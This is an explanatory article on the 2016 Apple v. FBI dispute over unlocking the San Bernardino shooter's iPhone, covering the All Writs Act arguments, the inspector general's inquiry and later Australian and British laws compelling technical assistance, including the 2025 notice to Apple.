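# Apple v. FBI (2016) and government power to make technology and AI companies remove safeguards

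## What did the FBI ask Apple to build, and how did the dispute end?

On 2 December 2015, Syed Rizwan Farook and his wife, Tashfeen Malik, shot and killed 14 people at the Inland Regional Center in San Bernardino, California. Both died in a shoot-out with police later that day. The FBI, which investigated the attack as terrorism, recovered an iPhone Farook had used but could not unlock it. In February 2016, a federal court ordered Apple to write software that would bypass the phone's security features. Apple refused, and the six-week court fight that followed is usually known as Apple v. FBI. It ended without a ruling on Apple's objections because someone else found a way into the phone.

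The dispute was over a safeguard, a technical or contractual limit a company puts on what its product can do or be used for. AI developers now also face the question of whether a government can make a company remove such a limit, especially since the Pentagon's 2026 demands on Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

### The phone and the lost backup

The phone was an iPhone 5c that belonged to Farook's employer, the San Bernardino County Department of Public Health. FBI agents found it in a car outside his home, and they had a search warrant and the county's consent to a search. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Motion to Compel Apple Inc. to Comply* (2016) explains why the government wanted the phone's contents. Farook had used the phone to communicate with Malik and apparently with some of the people he later killed. The last backup in iCloud, Apple's online storage service, dated from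 19 October, about six weeks before the attack, so anything newer might exist only on the phone. The couple had destroyed their personal phones.

Investigators might have reached the newer data by letting the phone make a fresh backup by itself. The county eliminated that option within hours of the attack when it remotely reset the iCloud password to try to get into the account. The Justice Department's motion attributed the reset to the phone's owner, the county. Apple engineer Erik Neuenschwander wrote in a sworn statement that the FBI had instructed the county to do it. Apple filed his statement with the *Supplemental Declaration of Nicola T. Hanna* (2016), a declaration by one of its lawyers.

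The reset may have made no difference. Perino, an FBI engineer, stated in *Declaration of Stacey Perino* (2016) that the phone was off when agents found it, and that an iPhone does not join a Wi-Fi network after a restart until someone enters the passcode. Perino tested this by leaving two other iPhones overnight in a chamber shielded from radio signals, and detected no Wi-Fi emissions. Neuenschwander corrected Perino's belief that iCloud backups are encrypted with the user's passcode, but did not address the Wi-Fi tests.

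### What the order required

An iPhone of this kind encrypts its data with a key made from the passcode and a 256-bit number that the factory fuses into the chip and that no software can read directly. Because that number stays in the phone, an investigator cannot copy the memory and guess passcodes on a faster computer. The guesses have to be made on the phone itself, where Apple had made guessing slow and risky. Somebody had to tap in each code by hand, and the phone imposed growing delays after failed attempts. After ten wrong guesses, it could also destroy the key material, leaving the data permanently unreadable. The user could switch this last feature on or off, and the FBI did not know which Farook had chosen.

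Farook's phone displayed a prompt for a four-digit passcode, which allows 10,000 possible codes. Ten guesses at a randomly chosen code would succeed one time in a thousand. The phone's limits on guessing made a weak passcode strong enough to stop the FBI.

The order was aimed at exactly these limits. Magistrate Judge Sheri Pym signed the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California's *Order Compelling Apple, Inc. to Assist Agents in Search* (2016) on 16 February, the day the government applied for it and before Apple had filed any reply. She issued it under the All Writs Act, a 1789 statute that lets federal courts issue orders needed to carry out their existing powers. Apple's help had to accomplish three things:

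1. bypass or disable the erase function, whether or not Farook had turned it on;
2. let the FBI submit passcodes electronically, through the phone's port, Bluetooth, Wi-Fi or another channel;
3. remove any delay between attempts beyond what the hardware itself causes.

Pym also suggested a method, a software file that would load into the phone's temporary memory and leave the installed operating system and Farook's data unchanged. Apple called this software GovtOS. Apple could use another method if the government agreed, could state its costs, and had five business days to object that the order was unreasonably burdensome. The FBI would guess the passcode itself, and the order did not require Apple to break the phone's encryption or read anything on it.

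How long would that take? Apple gave the relevant figure in its security guide of the time, in a passage that the technology blogger Gruber (2016) quoted the day after the order. The phone repeats the calculation that turns a passcode into a key many times over, on purpose, so that one attempt takes about 80 milliseconds. GovtOS would have left that delay in place. Multiplying it by the number of possible codes gives the time needed to try them all:

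| Passcode | Possible codes | Time to try all of them |
|---|---|---|
| Four digits | 10,000 | about 13 minutes |
| Six digits | 1,000,000 | about 22 hours |
| Six lowercase letters and digits | about 2.2 billion | about 5.5 years |

On average, a search finds the right code halfway through. Perino was more cautious and told the court that testing 10,000 codes would likely take less than a day, depending on how Apple configured the software. By either estimate, GovtOS would have let the FBI find a short numeric passcode quickly, but it would have been little help against a long one that mixed letters and numbers.

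### Why only Apple could supply the software

The FBI could not write GovtOS and load it without Apple because of code signing, a cryptographic check that lets an iPhone run only software Apple has approved. Apple uses a secret private key to compute a signature for each piece of software. The matching public key can verify a signature but cannot produce one, and the factory writes it into a part of the chip that nobody can alter afterwards. When the phone starts, the first code to run uses the public key to check that Apple signed the next piece. That piece checks the one after it, and so on up to the operating system. If a single character of the software changes, the signature no longer matches and the phone does not load it.

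The FBI already had much of what it needed besides Apple's signature. Two older models, the iPhone 3GS and iPhone 4, had a flaw in their startup code that let outsiders load unsigned software. The forensics company Cellebrite and the FBI had each built tools that used this flaw to guess passcodes without triggering delays or erasure. Apple fixed the flaw with the iPhone 4S in 2011. The FBI had since tried similar software on newer devices whose signature checks had already been defeated. It found the passcode of an iPhone 6 Plus without delays, but on an iPad Air 2 it ran into the delays and would probably have caused the device to erase itself. The code needed more work, but Perino's main point was that improving it would not help without Apple's signature.

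Neuenschwander argued that the same facts supported Apple. If the FBI and its partners could develop this sort of code, he said, they already had the capability they wanted Apple to supply. He also said Apple could not simply sign code written by outsiders, because it would first have to audit the code for malware, integrate it with its own, and put the result through its usual testing. This is a fair reply about the amount of labor involved, but it does not address the signature, which was the only thing the FBI could not make itself.

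Apple estimated that the job would take six to ten employees two to four weeks. In its *Government’s Reply in Support of Motion to Compel* (2016), the U.S. Department of Justice used the low end of that range and called six people out of 100,000 for two weeks a reasonable burden on a company of Apple's size. Neuenschwander answered that very few employees had the expertise, that they would have to leave their normal work on iPhone security, and that they might become targets for anyone who wanted the tool. Even so, a few weeks of engineering would hardly have troubled Apple, which was more worried about what would happen once GovtOS existed.

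### One phone or many

The government answered that the software could be contained. Under the order, Apple would code the phone's unique identifier into the software so that it would run only on that phone. Perino explained that Apple already did something similar with every update. The phone sends its identifier to an Apple server, and Apple includes it in the package it signs. Anyone who swapped in another phone's identifier would invalidate the signature. The software also never had to leave Apple, which could keep the phone on its premises, let the FBI submit passcodes remotely, and destroy the software afterwards.

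Neuenschwander called this description of Apple's process inaccurate. In the Hanna filing, he explained that Apple makes one operating system for each phone model, not a separate one for each phone. The phone's identifier is added only at installation, as part of the signature. Once GovtOS was written, Apple, or a malicious actor with enough access, would need "only minutes" to prepare it for another phone of the same model.

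Both engineers can be right, since they were describing different things. A file signed for Farook's phone would have been useless on any other phone as long as Apple's private key stayed secret, but the weakened operating system itself could have been reused repeatedly. The technical work for a second phone would have been trivial, and the only remaining barriers would have been Apple's control of its key and a judge's willingness to order another signature. The Justice Department's motion left room for this when it suggested that Apple could make clear that the software did not apply to other devices "without lawful court orders".

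In its last brief, the Department described a modest order about a single iPhone. Apple (2016) replied in its own last brief by quoting the FBI's director, James Comey, who had told Congress on 1 March that the broader question "goes far beyond phones or far beyond any case". Apple had the stronger argument on this point, because the identifier would have confined one copy of the software to one phone but would not have limited how many copies courts might later ask for.

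### A third party opens the phone

Pym had set a hearing for 22 March 2016, and by then Facebook, Google, Microsoft and other technology companies had filed briefs supporting Apple (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *In re Search of an Apple iPhone*). The day before the hearing, the government asked for a delay because an outside party had shown it a possible way to unlock the phone, and the hearing never took place. A week later the government reported that it had got into the phone. The next day Pym cancelled her original order and denied both sides' motions as moot, meaning there was nothing left to decide (Pym, 2016, *Order Vacating February 16, 2016 Order*). Eileen Decker, the chief federal prosecutor in Los Angeles, said the decision to end the case was based solely on the third party's help (Decker, 2016, *Statement of United States Attorney Eileen M. Decker on Government Request*).

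Comey would not name the vendor. Early press reports pointed to Cellebrite, but in April 2021 The Washington Post reported that the vendor was Azimuth Security, an Australian firm, and credited the researchers Mark Dowd and David Wang. Comey indicated that the FBI paid more than $1.3 million for the tool. It worked on the iPhone 5c and older models without a fingerprint sensor, and the FBI did not buy the rights to the technical details.

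The phone held only information about Farook's work and nothing about the plot, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Race to unlock San Bernardino shooter's iPhone was delayed by poor FBI communication* (2018). San Bernardino's police chief had said in a radio interview in February 2016, during the case, that this was possible. The FBI could not have known it without searching the phone, so the result is little evidence of whether the search was worth attempting.

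### How hard had the FBI looked?

On 10 March the government told the court that only Apple could remove the barriers on the phone, but six days later a vendor came forward with a way to unlock it. Amy Hess, a senior FBI official who had testified to Congress about the phone, became concerned that people in the bureau had known how to unlock it all along and kept quiet. Her concerns led to an inquiry by the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General, published as *A Special Inquiry Regarding the Accuracy of FBI Statements Concerning its Capabilities* (2018).

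The inspector general found that the FBI had no way into the phone when Comey testified in February and March 2016 or when prosecutors first went to court, so its statements were accurate when made. But the bureau's search for an alternative had gaps. Two FBI units worked on breaking into devices, one mainly for criminal cases and one with classified tools for national security. The criminal unit led the search. Its chief relied on a senior engineer who asked around informally, kept no record, and told him that he had checked with "everybody". The unit sought only techniques its partners already had, and did not ask them to try their outside vendors. It may also have worded its question in a way that led people to leave out classified techniques.

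The chief of the national security unit told investigators that nobody had asked him for help. He believed that long-standing policy barred the use of his unit's tools in criminal cases. He changed his mind because of a managers' meeting on 11 February, five days before the court order, at which a section chief appealed to anyone with any kind of solution. He then contacted his vendors. He knew that one of them had almost 90 percent of a method for this model and operating system but had put the project aside. By his account, the vendor prioritized the project at his request, and it demonstrated the result to FBI leaders on 20 March.

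After reading a draft, the FBI disputed part of this, saying that the vendor had developed the method on its own and without delay. The inspector general thought this was hard to reconcile with the testimony, including that of the criminal unit's chief, who had complained to his colleague about speeding up the solution. The chief admitted to investigators that he was frustrated when the case against Apple could no longer go forward, and that he had asked his colleague why he had brought in a vendor at all. Hess had feared that the chief was holding back a solution to win a favorable court ruling. She called the phone the "poster child" for the FBI's wider campaign about encryption it could not get past.

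The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group that had filed a brief in the case, took all this as support for its long-held suspicion that the FBI wanted a legal precedent more than it wanted the phone. The evidence doesn't establish that about the FBI as a whole. The inspector general found nobody who had hidden a working method, and Hess had pressed her subordinates to ask every unit for one. The evidence is much stronger against the criminal unit's chief, who was openly sorry to lose the case and, in the inspector general's view, may not have been interested in every possible solution. It also weakens the government's claim that it had no alternative to Apple. If the national security unit's chief remembered correctly, a vendor had been working for weeks at the FBI's request to finish the method that opened the phone when prosecutors told the court on 10 March that only Apple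 could help.

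## Did the law allow a court to order it?

Magistrate Judge Pym would have had to weigh three factors before enforcing her order under the All Writs Act, and one was whether the FBI had other ways into the phone. Neither side could cite an appeals court decision that applied those factors to a demand for new software that disables a product's safeguards.

The Act lets federal courts issue "all writs necessary or appropriate in aid of their respective jurisdictions", provided the writs are "agreeable to the usages and principles of law". A writ is a formal court order. The first Congress passed the Act in 1789 so that courts could do their work even when they needed procedures Congress had not foreseen. In San Bernardino, the government argued that because a court had issued a warrant for the search, it could also order the help needed to carry it out.

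### The telephone company case

The leading precedent is United States v. New York Telephone, a 1977 Supreme Court case. FBI agents investigating a gambling operation had a court's permission to use pen registers, devices that record the numbers dialed from a telephone line. The agents could not find a place to install the devices themselves without alerting the suspects, so they needed the telephone company to lease them a line. The company refused. By five votes to four, the justices upheld an order requiring it to help. They held that the All Writs Act can apply to people who have done nothing wrong if they are "in a position to frustrate the implementation of a court order".

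In *Government's Motion to Compel Apple Inc. to Comply* (2016), their first brief against Apple, prosecutors from the US Attorney's Office for the Central District of California drew from that ruling three factors for a court to consider. These were how close the company is to the matter, how heavy a burden the order would impose, and whether the company's help is necessary. All three weighed against the telephone company. Suspects were using its lines for a continuing crime, the work was slight and paid, and the Court saw no other way to get the information.

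### How close was Apple to the case?

Apple no longer owned Farook's phone, but it still controlled the software. The U.S. Department of Justice pointed out that Apple licenses its operating system to customers, decides through code signing what may run on it, sends out updates and collects data from phones in use. The Department considered Apple closer to the problem than the telephone company had been, because the telephone company had not arranged its wires to keep the FBI out. The Act was also not limited to utilities. Courts had used it to obtain records from a credit card company and security-camera tapes from a landlord.

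Apple replied that it did not own the phone, that it had no existing way to read it, and that the crime was over. In the government's examples, a company's product or premises had played some part in a continuing crime or a fugitive's escape. Apple argued that if a software license created a close enough connection, manufacturers would be tied to their customers' conduct forever.

Apple was far removed from the shooting but closely connected to the phone's lock, and the two sides disagreed about which mattered. The 1977 opinion gives some support to both positions, since the justices mentioned the criminal use of the phone company's lines as well as the company's power to frustrate a court order. An awkward consequence of the government's reading is that code signing, which protects iPhone owners from malicious software, also makes it easier for a court to force Apple to help.

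### What counts as a burden?

Apple estimated that the work would take up to ten employees a few weeks, which was not much of an obstacle. The two sides mainly disagreed about what kind of work a court may demand. The government relied on Mountain Bell, a 1980 decision of the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court whose rulings bind federal trial courts in California. In that case, a judge had ordered a telephone company to trace incoming calls, which involved programming twelve computers. The company complained that this drained its staff and equipment and made malfunctions more likely, but the Ninth Circuit upheld the order. The Third Circuit, another federal appeals court, had upheld a similar order in 1979. The U.S. Department of Justice concluded that making a company write code was nothing new.

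Apple checked the records to see what "programming" had meant. In Mountain Bell a technician had typed on a teletypewriter, and in the Third Circuit case the job had taken less than a minute. Both companies could already trace calls and did so themselves, for instance to find faults or identify nuisance callers. The Department noted in its brief that somebody must have spent longer developing the tracing programs. That is surely right, but no court had ordered that work. Apple had the stronger argument on this point, and the Ninth Circuit had called its own holding narrow. Still, the two cases make it hard to argue that a court can never order any programming, especially from a company whose business is writing software.

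Prosecutors argued that Pym could consider only the direct costs of compliance, not the danger to other iPhone users or the prospect of repeat requests. The Supreme Court's 1977 decision supported them on repeat requests. The justices had recognized that the telephone company would plainly face similar orders in future, but they weighed only the cost of the order before them.

Apple had more support in precedent for its argument about security risks. In Plum Creek, a 1979 case, the Ninth Circuit refused to order a lumber company to let its sawmill workers wear monitoring devices for a workplace-safety investigation, partly because the devices could catch in the machinery. In Mountain Bell, the same court considered whether the trace, combined with other court-ordered traces, might cause malfunctions. The Department answered that Plum Creek involved immediate physical danger, and that the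 devices there would only have saved investigators time. The precedents would probably have let Pym consider a security risk, but they concerned harm to a company's own staff and systems, not to millions of its customers.

Apple also objected on principle. The justices had remarked in 1977 that pen registers were not "offensive" to the telephone company, because it used them regularly. Apple had never built anything like GovtOS and said it would find doing so offensive. The government replied that Apple had no general objection to programming, and that telephone companies had raised the same concerns about privacy and customer trust and lost. This reply does not address the justices' reason, which was that the telephone company already used the device the FBI wanted.

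### Was Apple's help necessary?

In 1977 the Supreme Court found "no conceivable way" to carry out the surveillance without the telephone company. Apple treated this as the standard and argued that the FBI had not met it because the bureau had not shown that other agencies were unable to open the phone. Richard Clarke, a former White House counter-terrorism official, had said that every expert he knew believed the National Security Agency could open it.

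The U.S. Department of Justice replied that nothing in the 1977 opinion suggested the FBI had first asked the entire federal government for help. The Act's phrase "necessary or appropriate" is looser than strict necessity. The US Attorney's Office for the Central District of California said the FBI and Apple had also discussed four alternatives: call records, computers paired with the phone, a new iCloud backup and the older backups. It said Apple had conceded that none would be enough.

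The government's reading of the standard was reasonable, but its factual claim that only Apple could help, made in February and repeated on 10 March, was untenable by the end of March. A judge can also do little to check such a claim, because only the FBI knows which of its units and vendors it has asked.

### CALEA and the silence of Congress

Even if all three factors had favored the government, Apple argued, Congress had already settled the matter. The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act of 1994, known as CALEA, requires telephone carriers to build their networks so that investigators with a court order can intercept calls. Congress attached several limits to that duty:

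- CALEA does not authorize law enforcement agencies to require a specific design, or to prohibit a feature, in communications equipment and services.
- The duty to assist does not extend to "information services", which include electronic messaging and online storage.
- A carrier need not decrypt a customer's communications unless it supplied the encryption and has the information needed to undo it.

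Apple argued that the first two limits covered it because it provided iMessage and FaceTime. It also relied on the third, reasoning that if Congress had excused even telephone carriers from decrypting data they had no key to, it could hardly have left exempt companies open to a heavier duty. Apple quoted Louis Freeh, who as FBI director had told Congress that if companies handed over encrypted data, "that is my problem".

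The U.S. Department of Justice answered that CALEA governs communications in transit, but the FBI wanted data stored on a phone. The limit on design also applies only to what agencies may do under CALEA, and Pym's order came from a court acting under another statute. On the wording alone, the government was probably right, because a law that does not authorize something does not necessarily prevent other laws from authorizing it.

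Apple argued more broadly that Congress had repeatedly declined to go beyond existing law, and that the government was going to court to get around a debate it had been losing. The FBI had wanted for years to extend CALEA to companies like Apple, but in October 2015 the Obama administration announced that it was not seeking legislation. Apple cited an August 2015 email in which Robert Litt, the intelligence community's top lawyer, called the legislative environment "very hostile". Litt thought it "could turn in the event of a terrorist attack" and saw value in keeping options open.

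The Department argued that Congress's failure to pass a bill proves nothing, since legislators may think existing law already covers the matter. It relied on FTC v. Dean Foods, a 1966 case in which a federal agency had sought a court order under the All Writs Act. Congress had not acted on bills to give the agency that power, but the Supreme Court refused to infer from this any limit on the courts.

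### The New York drug case

On 29 February 2016, thirteen days after Pym's order, James Orenstein, a federal magistrate judge in Brooklyn, became the first judge to reject this use of the Act against Apple. His *Memorandum and Order* (2016) concerned an iPhone 5s that drug agents had seized in June 2014 from Jun Feng, a suspect in a methamphetamine case. The agents waited more than a year to seek a warrant to search the phone and then could not get past the passcode.

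The phone ran iOS 7, an older operating system that Apple could bypass without writing new software. Apple had helped the government in this way at least 70 times, and it supplied technical wording for the proposed order. But Orenstein declined to sign the order without hearing from Apple. He later asked the company whether the Act authorized such an order, and Apple then objected. Feng pleaded guilty three days after the hearing, but prosecutors still wanted the phone. By February, Apple and the government were fighting over similar requests in about a dozen cases.

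Orenstein accepted that the order would aid the court's jurisdiction and was "necessary or appropriate", but he questioned whether it was "agreeable to the usages and principles of law", as the statute also required. The government took this phrase to cover anything Congress had not prohibited, expressly or by implication. Orenstein thought that reading made the words "usages" and "principles" redundant. He imagined a president asking Congress to pass a bill authorizing this kind of order, and every member voting against it. Under the government's theory, a court could still issue the order, because Congress had refused to authorize it but had not prohibited it. He doubted that the Constitution would let courts give the executive a power the legislature had refused.

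He read the Act as giving courts no authority that Congress had considered and chosen not to grant. He also thought CALEA and related statutes together implied a prohibition, though he called this "a close call".

Orenstein then found that all three New York Telephone factors also favored Apple. The government had stressed that Feng only licensed the phone's software, but Orenstein answered that Feng was selling methamphetamine, not Apple's software. Apple was only declining to do the government's work, whereas the telephone company had kept agents off its property when they could otherwise have done the job themselves.

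In its San Bernardino brief, the U.S. Department of Justice objected that Orenstein had ignored Dean Foods, and that the Supreme Court had already rejected his worry about courts exercising legislative power in 1825. It also argued that he had invented a separate test from the statute's text, when the three factors were meant to be the whole test. The Department said his opinion did not mention Mountain Bell, but Orenstein had cited it in a footnote as a case that simply followed New York Telephone. Mountain Bell was also a Ninth Circuit ruling, which does not bind judges in New York.

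The Dean Foods objection is harder to dismiss. Congress had held no vote like the unanimous one Orenstein imagined. To show that Congress had considered the question, he cited, among other evidence, three bills from 2015 that would have barred the government from forcing companies to give such help. Congress had not passed those either, so its inaction supports the government about as well as it supports Apple.

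If Orenstein was right, the San Bernardino order had an even weaker legal basis than the one he refused to issue in New York. Prosecutors in New York had emphasized that they were not asking Apple to develop a capability it lacked. Orenstein observed that in California the government was now asking Apple to do that.

### Free speech and due process

Apple's constitutional arguments did not depend on the wording of any statute. The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people say things, and American courts have held that computer code can be speech. Apple argued that writing GovtOS would involve many expressive choices about the code's language, structure and explanatory comments. Apple had taken a public position on privacy when it designed its security features, and the order would make it write code that expressed the opposite view. Apple would also have to sign the code,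 which it described as endorsing software it considered dangerous. It warned that the government's theory would let the state force an artist to paint a poster if the purpose was legitimate.

The U.S. Department of Justice replied that the order compelled conduct, namely removing barriers from one phone, and affected speech only incidentally. It said Apple could write whatever comments it liked as long as the software worked, and that nobody outside the company would read the software. It also pointed out that witnesses have to testify whether they want to or not. Its main precedent was Rumsfeld v. FAIR (2006), in which the Supreme Court rejected law schools' claim that hosting military recruiters forced them to endorse the military's policies.

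Both sides quoted the same appeals court decision, Universal City Studios v. Corley (2001). The court treated code that conveys information as speech, but not what the code does when it runs. That distinction favored the government, which cared only about what GovtOS would do. The argument that signing the software would be compelled speech was more original, but an iPhone checks a signature mechanically, and the public would have known that Apple signed under protest.

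Apple's weakest argument was its due process claim, which took up a single paragraph of its last brief. Apple argued that forcing its engineers to spend weeks on work contrary to their values violated the Fifth Amendment, which bars the government from taking away liberty without due process of law. The Department compared this argument to Lochner, a discredited 1905 decision that struck down limits on bakers' working hours, and said that no precedent recognized a right not to develop source code.

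### The source-code footnote

Much of Apple's case rested on the objection to making a company create something. In a footnote, the U.S. Department of Justice suggested that Apple could avoid this by handing over its source code (the human-readable text of its programs) and its private signing key, which the FBI needed to modify the phone's software itself. The department said it had not demanded them because it thought Apple would find that "less palatable", but that if Apple preferred this option, its programmers would have less to do.

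Apple called this an implicit threat with "catastrophic" security implications. It would have been a far larger demand than GovtOS, because the signing key would have let the FBI approve software for any iPhone. Only the government's restraint would have limited its use to Farook's phone. Two pages later in the same brief, the Department described the code and key as "the keys to the kingdom" while arguing that Apple could be trusted to guard GovtOS too.

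The footnote cited a 2014 ruling in which the Fourth Circuit, another federal appeals court, upheld contempt penalties against Lavabit, a small encrypted email service that had failed to hand over a private encryption key. Investigators wanted the key to carry out a pen register order. The ruling gives less support than it appears to. As Orenstein noted, Congress has explicitly required private parties to assist with pen registers but has imposed no matching duty for ordinary search warrants. The Fourth Circuit also did not decide whether the pen register statute covered encryption keys, because Lavabit had not properly raised that objection in the trial court.

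### What still has legal force

Pym's order has no force, since she vacated it without ruling on Apple's objections. Orenstein's decision still stands, and other judges may find its reasoning persuasive, but it does not bind them. The law firm Bricker Graydon made this point soon after the ruling in *Another court weighs in on the iPhone battle*, and added that the facts differed from those in San Bernardino. The US Attorney's Office for the Eastern District of New York asked a district judge to overrule Orenstein in *The Government's Memorandum of Law in Support of Its Application* (2016). The case closed later that year, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *In re Order Requiring Apple Inc. to Assist in the Execution*.

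New York Telephone therefore still governs, and Mountain Bell also governs within the Ninth Circuit. The government has solid precedent for asking a company to use a capability it already has. But if the government asks a company to build a new tool that weakens the company's own product, a judge would have to apply the 1977 test to a burden the justices did not consider.

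## What have governments done since 2016 to obtain such help?

In April 2016, while prosecutors were still contesting Orenstein's ruling in New York, Senators Richard Burr and Dianne Feinstein, who led the Senate Intelligence Committee, drafted a bill to give courts the clear authority that the All Writs Act lacked. It would have required a company that received a court order for data to provide the data in readable form, or to give whatever technical help was needed to obtain it. The draft said it did not let officials dictate a product's design, but a company could hardly have obeyed it while selling encryption it could not undo. Security experts attacked the draft, the White House did not endorse it, and its sponsors never introduced it. A similar bill from three Republican senators in 2020 never reached a vote.

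### American police buy their way in

Without a new law, American investigators relied more and more on commercial tools. Cellebrite and a newer company, Grayshift, sold equipment that unlocks phones by exploiting flaws in them. By 2020 the research group Upturn had counted more than 2,000 US law enforcement agencies that had bought tools for searching phones. Apple kept fixing the flaws, so a tool that opened one model might fail on the next.

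The San Bernardino dispute nearly repeated itself after a Saudi air force trainee, Mohammed Alshamrani, killed three sailors at a naval base in Pensacola, Florida, in December 2019. He left two locked iPhones, one of which he had shot. In January 2020 Attorney General William Barr complained that Apple had given no substantive help. Apple answered that it had handed over gigabytes of data, including iCloud backups, but it would not build a way into the phones. The Justice Department never asked a court to make Apple do so. In May the FBI announced that it had opened both phones by itself and found evidence of Alshamrani's contacts with al-Qaeda.

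The Pensacola case is better evidence than San Bernardino that the government needs manufacturers' help, because these phones held something important and the FBI took about four months to reach it. But in both cases the FBI got in without Apple's help.

No US appeals court is known to have decided whether a judge can make a company write software that weakens its own product. In 2017 the Third Circuit upheld an All Writs Act order against a suspect who refused to decrypt his own hard drives, but such an order is much easier to justify than one requiring a manufacturer to build a new tool. Reuters reported that in 2018 a judge in California refused to hold Facebook in contempt for declining to help wiretap Messenger calls. That ruling is sealed, so other courts cannot use it as precedent.

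### Australia's three instruments

Australia's parliament created an express power in December 2018 with the Assistance and Access Act. Barr was soon citing Australia in his own demands for access, according to iTnews' *Assistance and Access Bill* coverage from July 2019. The Act reaches device makers and software developers as well as telephone carriers. The Department of Home Affairs' *Industry assistance under Part 15 of the Telecommunications Act 1997* describes three instruments:

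| Instrument | Compulsory? | What it covers | Who issues it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical assistance request | No | Voluntary help, with protection from civil liability | Heads of police and intelligence agencies |
| Technical assistance notice | Yes | Help the company is already able to give | Heads of police forces, the criminal intelligence commission and ASIO, the domestic security agency |
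| Technical capability notice | Yes | Building a new capability | The Attorney-General, with the Communications Minister's approval |

An assistance notice could have required Apple to bypass the passcode on Jun Feng's older iPhone, which Apple was already able to do. Requiring Apple to write GovtOS would have taken a capability notice, if the Act allowed it at all. Agencies still need a warrant or other authorization to access the data itself.

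The main limit is a ban on introducing a "systemic weakness" into any form of electronic protection, including encryption and authentication. The Act defines this as a weakness that affects a whole class of technology, but excludes one that a company introduces selectively into technology connected with a particular person. The Department of Home Affairs says agencies also cannot make a company build a decryption capability, and cannot stop it from fixing a security flaw.

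Applying the ban to GovtOS would have revived the two engineers' disagreement over one phone or many, this time as an argument about a definition. The government could have called the software selective, and Apple could have replied that the Act also rules out help that puts other people's information at risk.

Australian agencies have seldom used their power to compel help. In the year to June 2025, five agencies made 58 voluntary requests and issued no compulsory notices, according to the Department of Home Affairs' *Telecommunications (Interception and Access) Act 1979* (2026). The year before, agencies made 60 requests and issued two assistance notices. InnovationAus' *AFP uses encryption powers to order technical assistance* reported that those two notices were the federal police's first, and that only New South Wales Police had used the compulsory powers earlier. All 66 uses in 2022–23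 were voluntary requests, according to InnovationAus' *Use of encryption powers doubles but still no terrorism cases*.

These counts cover police and similar agencies but not ASIO, and they do not show why companies agreed. Some may have been glad to help, while others may have agreed because they knew a refusal could lead to a notice.

### How a British notice works

Britain's *Investigatory Powers Act 2016* is more direct about encryption. Under the Act, a technical capability notice may require a company to remove "electronic protection" that the company itself has applied. The notice obliges the company to be able to carry out warrants when they arrive. It does not itself authorize any surveillance, as the University College London lawyers Keenan and Basri (2026) point out in *The Ticker Tape*.

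The Home Secretary gives the notice and must consider it necessary for securing that ability and proportionate to its aim. She must first consult the company and take into account the likely benefits, the number of users, the cost and whether compliance is technically feasible. The decision then needs approval from a Judicial Commissioner, a current or former senior judge, who applies the principles of judicial review. This mainly means checking the Home Secretary's conclusions for legal error or unreasonableness, rather than deciding the matter again from scratch.

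Burden and necessity therefore matter in Britain too, but a minister weighs them in private before the company can challenge the result. The company must comply, and it needs the Home Secretary's permission to reveal that the notice exists. A notice can go to a company abroad and require it to act abroad.

A company can ask the Home Secretary to review a notice and need not comply in the meantime. In 2024 Parliament tightened this arrangement. The amended text, in the part of the Act called *Miscellaneous and general provisions*, contains three main changes:

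- During a review, the company must not make changes that would reduce its ability to assist.
- A notice lapses after two years unless the Home Secretary renews it or adds to it. Either step needs a commissioner's approval.
- Under a separate "notification notice", the Home Secretary can make a company that has assisted with warrants report specified changes before it makes them. This kind of notice does not need a commissioner's approval.

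The British government presented the *Investigatory Powers (Amendment) Act 2024* as a way for the agencies to keep pace with changing technology. The trade association techUK objected in its paper *The Investigatory Powers (Amendment) Bill* that the changes would worsen conflicts between British law and the laws of other countries.

### The order to Apple

On 7 February 2025 The Washington Post reported that the Home Secretary had served Apple with a technical capability notice in January. The notice targeted Advanced Data Protection, an optional iCloud setting that Apple introduced in late 2022. By default, Apple holds the keys to a customer's backups and can give investigators the contents, as it did with Farook's older backups. When a customer turns the setting on, the keys to most of the data exist only on the customer's own devices, so Apple cannot provide that data in readable form.

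The notice reportedly covered customers everywhere. Court documents obtained by Computer Weekly and reported in *Court dismisses Apple's appeal against Home Office backdoor* describe a duty to remove electronic protection where "reasonably practicable" and to provide access under a warrant.

Apple stopped offering the feature to new British users on 21 February, according to Hougen's *Apple Removes Advanced Data Protection for UK Users*. The withdrawal affected ten kinds of data, including backups, photos and notes, according to Apple's support page. Another fifteen kinds kept end-to-end encryption, as did iMessage and FaceTime. Apple could not switch the feature off for British customers who already had it, so it said they would have to do this themselves.

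The withdrawal gave the government much of what it wanted in Britain, because it left new customers with a system in which Apple holds the keys. Martin (2026), in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*, concludes that Apple appears to have effectively complied. The withdrawal did not satisfy the reported demand for access to the data of customers in other countries, and that demand caused the trouble with Washington.

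### American pressure and a narrower notice

Tulsi Gabbard, then US Director of National Intelligence, wrote on 25 February 2025 that she shared lawmakers' "grave concern" about the order. She said such access would violate Americans' privacy and create a vulnerability hostile actors could exploit. President Trump compared the order to something "that you hear about with China". Both statements appear in *Apple Inc v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2025), an early ruling by the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about British surveillance powers.

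On 19 August Gabbard announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand for access to Americans' encrypted data. Six weeks later the Financial Times reported that the Home Office had issued a new order in September that covered only British users. British officials told the newspaper that the US government was no longer pressing them to withdraw it. The tribunal dismissed Apple's first claim on 6 October because of a "change in circumstances".

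Diplomacy ended the first notice before any court had ruled on its legality. The US government, which had itself demanded GovtOS in 2016, objected on behalf of Americans and protected Apple's foreign customers only incidentally. It seems to have lost interest once the order no longer covered Americans.

### Arguing about an order nobody may mention

Britain's Home Office wanted even the existence of Apple's court case kept secret, whereas the fight over Pym's order took place in public. It asked the tribunal not to list the March 2025 hearing publicly, which the judges said would be "a truly extraordinary step". In April they also rejected its attempt to conceal Apple's name and the subject of the case.

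The government still refused to confirm or deny that a notice existed. In February 2026 the ICO, Britain's information regulator, accepted a refusal of this kind under freedom of information law in *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (2026). Apple brought a second claim in July. Two members of the US Congress wrote to the tribunal that Britain had let Apple brief the US Vice President and Attorney General but prohibited it from discussing the issue in more detail with Congress.

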